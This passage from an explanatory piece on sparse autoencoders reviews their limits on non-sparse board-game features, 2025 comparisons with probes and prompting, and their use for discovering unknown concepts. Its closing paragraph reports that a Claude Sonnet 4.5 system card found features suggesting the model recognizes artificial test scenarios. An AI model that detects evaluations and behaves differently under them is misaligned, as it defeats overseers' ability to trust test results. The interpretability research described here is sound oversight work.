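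The autoencoder missed 95% of the board information that was there in linear form, but the board breaks the method's main assumption, that only a few features are active at once. Every square is always in one of its three states, so 64 of the 192 features are active in every position. An autoencoder that keeps only a few coefficients active can't represent them all separately. The result therefore shows that a model can have real, linear features that a sparse autoencoder will mostly miss because they aren't sparse. It is weaker evidence about language, where most topics and words are rare. Heap and colleagues make a similar point about board games, and mention a 2024 study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

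### Comparisons with simpler methods

If dictionary elements were a model's own features, they should be good tools for detecting and changing what it represents. In 2025, three groups compared them with simpler methods, and the results were discouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on dictionary coefficients and on raw activation vectors for 113 classification datasets, including in situations where the coefficients ought to help, such as when examples were few or labels were wrong. Probes on the coefficients did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that prompting steered models better than autoencoders did, and that the difference between two average activation vectors detected concepts better. At Google DeepMind, Smith,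 Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that probes for harmful requests generalized better to new kinds of data when trained on the raw vectors. The DeepMind team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a similar comparison outside language, using steering tests with 15 dictionaries. All of them beat a random direction of the same size, so they had learned something real, but 13 did worse than a simple difference of averages. Changing only the random seed changed the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, and reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would do well. Success or failure with one dictionary may therefore be weak evidence about the method.

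These comparisons give the simpler methods an advantage because someone has already named the concept and collected the labeled examples a probe needs. A dictionary can be learned without either. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), by Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and three colleagues, defends the method on this basis. For example, nobody would have trained a probe for base64 strings that contain ordinary text, but once a dictionary element for them turned up, Bricken and colleagues could check it by decoding the strings. A dictionary used this way doesn't have to be complete or unique, as long as someone tests each discovery by other means.

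Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes this kind of exploration. Researchers searched for dictionary elements that became more active during training. Some of those they found responded to fake or suspicious content, a sign that the model might be recognizing artificial test scenarios.
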